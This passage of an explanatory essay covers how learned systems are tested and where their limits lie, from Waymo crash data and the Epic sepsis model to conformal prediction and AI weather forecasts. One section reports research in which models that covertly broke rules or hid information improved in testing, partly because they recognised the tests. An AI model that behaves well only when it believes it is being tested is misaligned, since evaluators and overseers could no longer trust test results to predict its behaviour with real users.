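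Waymo, which grew out of Google's project and runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are slightly too narrow because they leave out uncertainty in the human crash rate.

| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
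|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo based the human figures on police reports and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out motorways. It gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raised the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police, so the 82 per cent reduction for injuries depends partly on a national estimate of under-reporting. It made no such adjustment for airbag deployments, where the reduction is almost the same.

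The figure for serious injuries depends on very few crashes. Waymo classifies them from police reports and lists a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. But even if three more crashes had caused serious injuries, the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

The human drivers in all of these comparisons include drunk and distracted ones and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which also used a more demanding comparison group, drivers of the newest cars. Waymo's property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for all drivers and 86 per cent lower than for this group. For bodily injury claims, the reductions were 92 and 90 per cent. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, though the study doesn't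 compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers.

Earlier results support the same conclusion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury, and another over 56.7 million, in which crashes between vehicles at intersections fell most. Waymo's own researchers carried out both, but outsiders can repeat the calculations because American law requires companies to report such crashes and Waymo publishes its mileage and crash lists. The paper notes that such comparisons are possible only for companies that publish their mileage. Its own analysis covers every company that files crash reports, so it can compare only the types of crash, not how often they happen.

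The average again combines different results. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than expected, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The reduction in all injury crashes was 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles, partly because human drivers crash much more often in San Francisco. The cities in the data get little snow, so the record is poor evidence of how Waymo would perform in a snowy city. The record also combines many versions of the software, so the newest version may be better or worse than the average.

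Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate result for deaths, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant one. At the 2013 national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would have led to about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's true death rate were 80 per cent lower than the national rate, it would need about 580 million miles for a good chance of showing an improvement. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could reach that total in another year and a half. At that pace, the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20 per cent improvement would take more than 50 years. These are rough estimates, because the national rate includes motorways and motorcycles.

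The record now gives strong evidence that the taxis are in fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the streets they serve. That evidence didn't exist when the first passengers rode, and Kalra and Paddock were right that test driving couldn't supply it in advance. Waymo says it approves each release through a separate safety argument, which includes simulation and other tests.

### Faulty benchmarks

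The statistical margins are valid only if the tester marks the answers correctly. The text or computer code that a language model produces is harder to mark than the output of a program that multiplies numbers.

SWE-bench Verified is a *benchmark* (a standard set of test tasks) of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

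That is at least 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. Hoeffding's margin for 500 random problems is about 6 points, so the marking could distort a score much more than chance would. Adding more problems of the same kind would shrink the margin without reducing the distortion.

OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which tends to raise their scores, whereas the faulty tests lower them. The final score alone doesn't show which effect is larger. The audit focused on problems that models often failed, so it doesn't show how common faulty tests are in the rest of the benchmark.

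### Models that recognise tests

A tester also has to assume that a model will behave in use as it did in the test. A bridge can't respond to being tested, but a language model's output depends on everything in its input, including signs that the situation is artificial.

In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. In their tests, the training cut the rate of such actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the models don't identify the situation as a test.

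If a model completes 3,000 randomly chosen tasks without a harmful action, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on its rate of harmful actions. But if the model recognises nine in ten of those tasks as tests and always behaves well in them, only the other 300 are evidence about its behaviour in use, and the limit rises to 1 per cent. If it recognises all 3,000, the tests provide no limit. The tester usually doesn't know how many tasks the model recognised.

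Models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it in their reasoning, so counting such mentions can't show how often they recognise one. A tester could instead check a random sample of what a model does for real users, where there is no artificial situation to recognise. But any harmful action she found that way would already have affected someone.

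## Can a learned model's limits be known before it fails?

An engineer can calculate where Euler's column formula stops applying from a rod's dimensions and the yield stress of its steel, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate which inputs a large neural network can't handle. The obvious substitute is to check whether an input falls within the range of the training data.

### Why ranges stop working

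The woman with the stopwatch had one input, so her range was easy to state. She timed pendulums from 0.2 to 1 m, and 10 m is clearly outside. Now suppose a model uses 100 independent measurements of a patient. For each one, the developer declares the range that contains the central 99 per cent of the training values. The chance that an ordinary patient is inside all 100 ranges is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

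The rule would therefore reject 63 per cent of ordinary patients. With 10 measurements it would reject about 10 per cent. To accept 99 per cent of patients, the developer would have to widen each range until it covered 99.99 per cent of the values, but the ranges would then exclude very little.

Real measurements are rarely independent, which causes the opposite problem. A height of 1.90 m and a weight of 45 kg are each within the usual range for adults, but an adult with both would be dangerously underweight. Checking each measurement against its own range would accept this patient even if the training data contained nobody similar.

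Mathematicians define interpolation in a way that takes combinations of inputs into account. With two inputs, each training example is a point on a sheet of paper. If you put a pin at each point and stretched a rubber band around them all, the area inside the band would be the *convex hull*. The same idea works for any number of inputs. A prediction is interpolation if its inputs lie inside the hull and extrapolation if they lie outside it.

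Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that large networks almost always extrapolate by this definition. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball, which implies that in 100 dimensions a new point will probably be outside the hull unless there are about 11 trillion examples. They also tested real pictures, using the 512 numbers that a trained network computes for each image. With 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90 per cent of the test images were inside the hull of a million training images. The share fell to 26 per cent with 20 numbers and 1 per cent with 30. Since such networks often classify new images well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor sign of whether a model will be accurate.

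*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) objects that images have many pixels but often lie on a much simpler surface within the space of possible pixel values. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this objection, showing that even points along a single curve can be hard to enclose if the curve bends through many dimensions.

A circle shows how both sides can be right. If 1,000 points are evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 1 m, any new point on the circle is outside their hull, but by at most 0.005 mm, and it has a close neighbour on each side. Predicting at that point is extrapolation by the definition, but it has little in common with predicting a 10 m pendulum from five short ones. The hull is too strict a limit for a model with many inputs, and the dispute doesn't settle what should replace it.

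### Shortcuts and equal scores

A model can be wrong about a new case close to its training data if it learned the wrong thing from that data. In what Grote and colleagues call *shortcut learning*, a model becomes accurate by using features whose connection with the answer does not hold in other settings. The wolf classifier that responded to snow is an example. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous.

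The ink was a good clue in those pictures, perhaps because the doctors knew things about the patients that the photographs didn't show. Held-out pictures from the same clinics would include the same ink, so a network that relied on it would still score well on them. But a network meant to help with diagnosis would often be used on lesions that no one had marked yet.

Any accurate network trained on those pictures would probably use the ink. D'Amour and colleagues are more concerned with a different problem, which they call *underspecification*. The same training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere, so the developer can't use the score to choose between them.

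Their simplest example is the susceptible–infected–recovered model of epidemics. It has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease and the number of days *D* the person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference. The table shows two pairs of values that give the same early growth.

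| β per day | *D* | Early growth | Peak share of people infected at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 days | 10% a day | 15% |
| 0.6 | 2 days | 10% a day | 1.5% |

No test on early cases can distinguish these models, though one predicts ten times as many people ill at the peak. In this example the equations are exactly right and only the data are insufficient. Epidemiologists solve the problem by getting *D* from another source, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

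Neural networks have far more unknowns, and the random numbers at the start of training partly determine their values. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in those random numbers. Accuracy on ordinary held-out images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. But average accuracy on pixelated images was only about 20 per cent, so most of the loss was common to all 50 networks, and choosing the best one would have recovered little of it.

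D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, which differed in the same way, on pictures from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Accuracy varied more between networks on these pictures than on the standard test. Two of the networks gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. A hospital that bought one of these networks could not have learned from its test score how reliable its probabilities would be with the new camera.

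In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with just one input. They trained a network on a noisy wavy line between 20 and 40, then tested it between 0 and 50. Across 1,000 random starts, the fit to the training data hardly changed, but the typical error on the wider range varied from 29 to 185.

### The Epic sepsis model

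Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for medical records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic used data from 405,000 patient encounters to develop and validate the model. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

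Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the hospitalisations. The usual measure of such a model is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a random patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model gave alerts for 18 per cent of hospitalised patients but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis.

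The study had too many patients for chance to explain this gap. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons from Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. So the model was partly predicting what doctors had already noticed. Singh said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but wasn't wrong. Checking whether Michigan's patients resembled Epic's would not have been enough to reveal the problem, because much of it came from how Epic had defined sepsis and dated its onset.

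Results also differed between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the model in which the AUC ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. All four systems had adjusted the model first, so the results don't show how it performs without adjustment. The alerts may also have led doctors to order some of the tests and antibiotics the study used to define sepsis, though sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived.

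The new version still has no single alert threshold that is safe for every hospital. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

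### Distance from the data and disagreement between models

Local tests can find such limits, but they take time and need known outcomes. Several methods are designed to flag likely failures from the input alone. One measures how far a new case is from the training data and withholds a prediction if the distance is too great.

When there are many inputs, distance can also fail to reveal an abnormal one. With 100 independent measurements, as before, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the distance between two random patients is about √200, or 14.1, and nearly all such distances are between 12 and 16. Suppose one patient has a single measurement 5 standard deviations from the average, which would occur by chance less than once in a million patients. A doctor would notice that value at once, but her typical distance from the others rises only to √224, or 15.0, which is still ordinary.

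Developers can instead measure distance using features that a network has learned, though the network may have learned to ignore what makes the new case unusual. They also have to decide how quickly uncertainty should grow with distance. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) shows how much this choice matters for a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives wider margins of error farther from its data. On data about ship engines, one version's margins included every true value at speeds above the training range, but they were twice as wide as the whole range of possible values, too wide to be useful to an engineer. Another version, chosen because it did better on the training data, had narrower margins that missed a fifth of the true values.

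Disagreement between models is another warning sign. A developer can train several networks from different random starts and treat an input as unfamiliar if their answers differ widely. This works because of underspecification, which lets networks that fit the same training data differ elsewhere. Kutz's 1,000 networks agreed between 20 and 40 and disagreed outside that range, so comparing even a few of them would probably have revealed the limit. The method fails if the networks share a mistake. For example, ten networks that all rely on surgical ink to detect cancer may agree that an unmarked cancer is harmless.

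A developer could also train a second model to predict when the first will fail, as *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes. But the second model is also learned and has its own limits.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* works with any model and, unlike these warnings, comes with a guarantee. The developer sets aside some cases with known answers, called calibration cases, and uses the model's errors on them to decide how wide to make the margins around its predictions.

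Suppose a network predicts the strength of concrete, and an engineer wants a range that will include the true strength 90 per cent of the time.

1. She runs the network on 999 calibration cases and records how far each prediction is from the measured strength. These are the error scores.
2. She sorts the scores from smallest to largest.
3. She takes the one in position 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900. Say it is 4 MPa.
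4. For each new batch of concrete, she reports the prediction plus or minus 4 MPa. If the network predicts 34 MPa, the reported range is 30 to 38 MPa.

The new batch will also have an error score, which she doesn't know yet. With the 999 old scores, that makes 1,000. If the new batch is no different in kind from the old ones, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 positions when the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. The chance that it is among the lowest 900, and so no larger than 4 MPa, is exactly 900/1,000, or 90 per cent (ignoring ties). She can work this out without a theory of concrete or any knowledge of the network. The chance is also 90 per cent for a bad network, but the margins are wider.

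"No different in kind" here means that the cases must be *exchangeable*, so that every order in which they could have arrived was equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging source meet this condition, but the guarantee no longer applies to concrete from a new supplier, because those cases are not exchangeable with the earlier ones.

Like the multiplier's failure rate, the 90 per cent is an average. Suppose 95 per cent of batches are ordinary concrete and 5 per cent are a lightweight kind that the network predicts badly. The margins could include the true strength for 94 per cent of the ordinary batches and only 14 per cent of the lightweight ones, and the overall rate would still be 90 per cent. The 90 per cent is also an average over the possible sets of calibration cases. With 999 cases, the true rate for any one set is usually between 88 and 92 per cent.

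### Tests under shift

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven sets of engineering data, with margins meant to include the true value 95 per cent of the time. They first tested the methods under the same conditions as in training, then under a mild shift, in which the new cases overlapped with the old ones but were more extreme on average. They also tested hard shifts, including concrete older than any in the training data, a power plant in hotter weather than any in the training data, and jet engines with a new kind of fault.

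| Method | Same conditions | Mild shift | Worst subgroup, mild shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| Five networks combined | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Basic conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Conformal prediction with a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of the cases it answered |

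The weighted method gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one, and gives no margin if too few do. Under hard shift, it gave no margin in 85 per cent of cases on average. This is sensible when the data contain no information about the new conditions, but the margins it does give can still be wrong. For old concrete, it gave margins in only 3 per cent of cases, and a third of those missed the true strength.

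Some of the models predicted buildings' heating needs by sorting the buildings into groups with similar features. The training buildings had window areas of up to 25 per cent on the scale used, so the models put buildings with 40 per cent in the 25 per cent group. They predicted 22.8 kWh per square metre for these buildings, when the true average was 25.4, and their margins included the true value at most 4 per cent of the time. Conformal prediction could not help much, because it had set the margins using buildings whose heating needs the models predicted well.

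The hard shifts were deliberately severe, and seven small datasets can't show how often such conditions arise in practice. But the air-quality data came from a real sensor that researchers had calibrated before December and left running through the winter. For each input, at most 1.6 per cent of the winter readings were outside the earlier range, but cold weather and ageing had changed the relation between the sensor's signal and the true pollution level. The Gaussian process's margins included at least 93 per cent of the true values before the winter, but only 69 to 74 per cent from December to March. Checking the range of each input separately would have given little warning, and only comparison with a reference instrument revealed the size of the problem.

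Repeated measurements can break the guarantee without any visible shift in the data. When Lawal and colleagues let readings from the same jet engine appear in both the training and the calibration data, basic conformal prediction included 90 per cent of the true values for new engines instead of 96, because the model had already been trained on the engines used for calibration.

Other recent tests gave similar results. *KMM-CP* (2026) measured the average gap between target and actual coverage for models that predict the properties of molecules. In a dataset recording whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain, the gap was 3.5 percentage points on randomly chosen molecules and 46 points on molecules with different structures. In a dataset on activity against HIV, it rose from 0.4 to 18 points.

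Detecting a shift is also easier than knowing whether it matters. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied business data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests detected a shift in every task, but they could not distinguish the tasks where conformal prediction failed badly from those where it still worked. A method that keeps adjusting the margins as new answers arrive restored the promised average coverage but made the margins much less informative.

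### How regulators turn limits into conditions of use

Regulators have to act without a perfect warning method, so they usually ask the developer to declare a domain of applicability, the set of inputs and conditions for which evidence supports the model's accuracy. They then restrict the model's use to that domain.

Chemistry has the longest experience of defining a model's limits in advance. Toxicologists use models that predict a chemical's properties, such as its toxicity to fish, from its structure. In 2004 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for judging these models. A model should have a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of its fit and predictive power, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The domain might include a range of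 molecular weights and a list of chemical groups that appeared in the training data. A molecule with a group not on the list is outside the domain, however well the model scored on other molecules.

For self-driving cars, the declared domain is the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the developer designed the system to work. It may specify types of road, speeds, weather, times of day and particular cities. Aviation regulators use the same term for the conditions that a learned component must handle. For a network that finds runways in camera images, these might include distance, angle of approach, light and rain. The developer must show that the training and test data cover these conditions, and the aircraft needs some way to detect when it has left them.

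The FDA's "context of use" limits a model's use by describing the question the model will help to answer and the role its output will play in the decision. Two hospitals that give identical inputs to a model that predicts side effects may still need different evidence if they use its scores differently.

| Approach | What the developer declares | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | Kinds of chemical the model covers | In use since 2004; the OECD added a framework for assessing models and single predictions in 2023. EU chemicals law accepts a prediction in place of a test only inside the domain |
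| Operational design domain, driving | Roads, speeds, weather and places | EU rules from 2022 require it for approval of fully automated vehicles |
| Operational design domain, aviation | Operating conditions for the learned component | The EU Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance in 2024 and proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 |
| FDA context of use | The question and the model's role in the decision | Draft guidance for drug decisions, January 2025; the FDA and its European counterpart included the idea in joint principles in January 2026 |

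A model's declared domain covers the conditions for which there is evidence that it works, but the model may also work outside them. For example, a self-driving car may drive well in snow even if its developer never tested it there. The stated range of the Dittus–Boelter formula is similar in this respect.

The domain can also be wrong because the list of conditions omits one that matters. An engineer includes the Reynolds number in a formula's range because fluid mechanics shows that it matters. The developer of a skin-cancer network might list the camera, the lighting and the patient's skin type without thinking to include ink. The OECD's request for a mechanism partly addresses this problem, because someone who knows how a chemical harms fish has a reason to treat certain chemical groups as important. But the OECD asks for a mechanism only if possible, and developers often can't provide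 one for a large neural network.

### Models with no declared domain

People use general-purpose language models for legal questions, computer code, medical advice and poems. The input can be any text, so there is no short list of measurable conditions, and outsiders usually don't know exactly what was in the training data. Since August 2025, EU law has required providers of such models to document the tasks the models are intended for. This is useful, but it is not evidence that a model does those tasks well.

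Statistical guarantees can apply to a language model, but they weaken as the questions change. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a model on school maths problems, aiming for 88 per cent coverage, then tested it on increasingly different material, up to very difficult science questions. Coverage stayed well above a theoretical minimum, but that minimum falls as the new questions become less like the old ones, so coverage could stay above it and still miss the 88 per cent target. Calculating the minimum also requires knowing how different the new questions are.

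The approach works better if the user restricts the model to a specific domain. Suppose a company uses a language model only to read the amount due on its suppliers' invoices. It can draw 999 recent invoices at random, check the model's answers by hand and apply the steps that worked for concrete. It can send invoices in an unfamiliar format to a clerk, and repeat the check whenever it gets a new supplier or a new version of the model. The company could then be justified in trusting the model to read invoices, but these checks would give it no reason to trust the model's tax advice.

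Philosophers have defended this kind of local trust. Grote and colleagues describe Stefan Buijsman's proposal that a process can be reliable enough to justify a belief if it is reliable in circumstances similar to the actual ones, even if it isn't reliable everywhere. People can say fairly well what "similar" means for invoices, but often can't for an open conversation. A question about a common drug and one about a rare drug may look almost the same, yet the model's training data may include thousands of pages about the first drug and hardly any about the second.

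A user can apply the method of disagreement to a single model by asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. She has good reason to doubt answers that conflict, but the model may also repeat a mistake from its training data every time, so she still needs to look up the dose of a rare drug even when the answers agree.

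## Do accurate learned models learn the underlying laws?

The woman with the stopwatch could have found the right pendulum formula from her data alone if she had happened to fit a power law. A neural network might likewise learn something equivalent to the laws of its subject, and its developers would then have good reason to expect it to work outside its training data. A high test score can't show that this has happened, because the cubic she fitted also matched the data closely.

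Weather forecasting is a good place to look for an answer. Physics-based and learned models forecast the same weather every day from nearly the same observations, and forecasters find out within days which forecasts were more accurate.

### How the two kinds of weather model work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes. In HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), each box is about 10 km wide. The model starts from an estimate of the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in every box. It then solves the equations for air motion, heat and water vapour, advancing the forecast a few minutes at a time.

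Many clouds and gusts are smaller than a box, so the equations can't represent them directly. Meteorologists estimate their overall effect with simpler formulas, such as one for how quickly the rising air in a storm cloud mixes with the drier air around it. They choose some of the constants in these formulas by comparing forecasts with observations, so a physics-based forecast rests partly on empirical rules.

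Weather services usually add another fitted step at the end. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested a common version called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). It takes an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and corrects their average:

expected temperature = *a* + *b* × (ensemble average) + seasonal adjustment

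A similar formula corrects the spread of the forecasts. Together the two formulas have six fitted numbers for each place and each lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). With 351,848 land points and ten lead times, that makes about 21 million numbers, although only six affect any one forecast.

A learned weather model replaces the physical equations with a neural network. The network takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later, and forecasters feed its output back in to predict further ahead. Developers usually train these networks on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, often using the years 1979 to 2017. A trained network can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer.

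Learned weather models still depend on physics indirectly. ECMWF made ERA5, their training data, by combining observations with an older version of its physics-based model, which filled the gaps between measurements. The training examples therefore approximately follow the laws of physics, and a network could learn some consequences of those laws without containing any of the equations. Most learned models also start each forecast from conditions that a weather centre estimated in the same way.

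### Everyday accuracy

Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's ensemble of 50 physics-based forecasts with two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, both operational versions of Google DeepMind models. They tested forecasts of air temperature over land throughout 2022. Their main score measures how far the whole range of forecasts was from what happened, so a forecaster can't improve it just by making the range very wide or very narrow.

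Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 reduced this error by 25 per cent compared with ECMWF's ensemble, and WeatherGen reduced it by 17 per cent. But applying EMOS, a short fitted formula that contains no meteorology, to ECMWF's forecasts reduced it by 14 per cent. Since EMOS achieved most of WeatherGen's improvement, WeatherGen's advantage in ordinary weather is poor evidence that the network learned any laws.

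These results apply to ECMWF's 2022 system. ECMWF has since made its ensemble more detailed, and since 2025 it has also run its own learned model alongside the physics-based one.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A model that has learned the laws should cope with weather more extreme than its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2018 and 2020 in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a value as a record if it went beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with neighbouring places counted separately.

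This is a stricter test than the convex hull, because a record falls outside the range of a single quantity that everyone agrees is important.

Over the whole of 2020, two learned models, GraphCast and FuXi, forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES had smaller errors than both, and than a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, at almost every lead time. The learned models usually underestimated the heat, cold or wind, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if each forecast were capped near that record. A model capped at 38 °C would be wrong by 1 °C on a day that reached 39 °C and by 4 °C on a day that reached 42 °C.

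Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models could not extrapolate, whereas physical principles allowed HRES to do so. Wessel and colleagues think much of the gap comes from comparing two different kinds of forecast. Developers trained these models to minimize squared error, and the forecast that minimizes it is the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather.

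Suppose the present conditions lead to 35 °C seven times in ten and 40 °C three times in ten, and the record is 38 °C. The average is

0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 40 = 36.5 °C

A perfect forecast of the average would never predict a record here, even though records happen on three days in ten. A model that produced one realistic outcome each time would predict 40 °C three times in ten, so it would correctly predict some of the records but also give some false alarms.

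Averaging therefore explains why a learned model would forecast too few records, but it doesn't fully explain the larger errors. On days that reach 40 °C, the average is always wrong by 3.5 degrees, a squared error of 12.25. The single realistic forecast is right three times in ten and wrong by 5 degrees the rest of the time, so its mean squared error is 0.7 × 25 = 17.5. If both models had the same information, the average would still do better on record days, so something else must have helped HRES.

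### How the choice of score changes the winner

HRES may forecast too many records. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this with forecasts for 2022 in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* Zhang worked on both studies. The table converts the 2026 paper's percentages into counts per 100 heat records that occurred, over lead times from one to ten days.

| Model | Records it forecast | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
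|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

HRES correctly forecast the most records but also gave by far the most false alarms. A score that covers only days with records ignores those false alarms, so it favors models that forecast extremes too often. HRES generally came first when Biegert and colleagues used such a score. But at longer lead times it did worse than all three learned models on a score that also counts false alarms and can weigh them three times as heavily as misses.

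A user could choose between these models by comparing the harm done by a miss with the harm done by a false alarm. HRES had about 26 fewer misses than Aurora and 88 more false alarms. If the harm doesn't vary from one miss to another, or from one false alarm to another, HRES is the better choice when a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. A city that opens cooling centres before a heatwave might well prefer HRES, while a company that shuts a factory on each warning might prefer Aurora.

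Overprediction can't be the whole explanation, however. HRES forecast slightly too few cold records, yet it generally had smaller errors on them than the learned models did. Zhang and colleagues also repeated their comparison on events selected by the forecast instead of the outcome, which avoids rewarding overprediction, and HRES still did better than the operational version of GraphCast. Part of the remaining gap may come from the reference data, because ECMWF produces them with a system closely related to HRES. It's also plausible that the learned models do have difficulty extrapolating.

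Biegert and colleagues also separated how much information a forecast contains from how closely its numbers match reality. A thermometer that always reads 2 degrees too low is still informative, because its owner can correct for the error. The models' forecasts were fairly similar in how much information they contained, although Pangu-Weather's were consistently the least informative. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied a statistical correction to each model before comparing them, and found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than HRES in most settings, including at record levels. Such a correction uses the outcomes of the same forecasts, so the result shows how well the models could perform if corrected more than how well they performed when the forecasts were issued.

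### Learned ensembles on record heat

Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by comparing ensembles, because both systems then give probabilities for a range of outcomes. The heat records of 2022 did not support Zhang and colleagues' expectation that learned ensembles would have similar difficulty with records. They had expected this because developers train the ensembles on the same history. Wessel and colleagues scored each system by the squared difference between the probability it gave to a record and the outcome, counted as 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

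| System | Error in record probabilities, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | Baseline | 39–45% |
| ECMWF ensemble with EMOS | 14% lower | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% lower | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% lower | 9–17% |

In the July 2022 heatwave, for example, London was hotter on 19 July than at any time in its July record for 1979 to 2017. Even 12 hours ahead, all 50 of ECMWF's forecasts were too cool, while the learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

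The fitted correction, EMOS, almost eliminated the physics-based ensemble's extra misses. This suggests that the ensemble missed events partly because its forecasts were too cool and too close together, and not necessarily because of its equations. But EMOS also forecast records too often, and its probabilities didn't match those of the learned ensembles.

The result also depends on which dataset is treated as the true weather. In 2022 ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned ensembles clearly did better than the physics-based ensemble against the operational analysis, which the table uses. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble gave better record probabilities at some times of day. Wessel and colleagues therefore also tested the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. In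 that test, the learned ensembles' errors in record probabilities were lower than the physics-based ensemble's by 7 to 10 per cent at three days ahead and by 16 to 19 per cent at three and a half days.

This is good evidence for trusting the learned ensembles on heat like that of 2022, though it covers one year and one kind of weather. It is weaker evidence that they had learned the underlying laws. 40 °C was new for London but not for Seville, and a network trained on global data might use what happened in one place to forecast another. The training data for some models in these studies also included years after 2017, so a value counted as a record may not have been new to the model.

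### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Researchers can be sure that a type of event is absent from the training data if they remove it themselves. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an early learned weather model. A *gray swan* is an extreme event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example.

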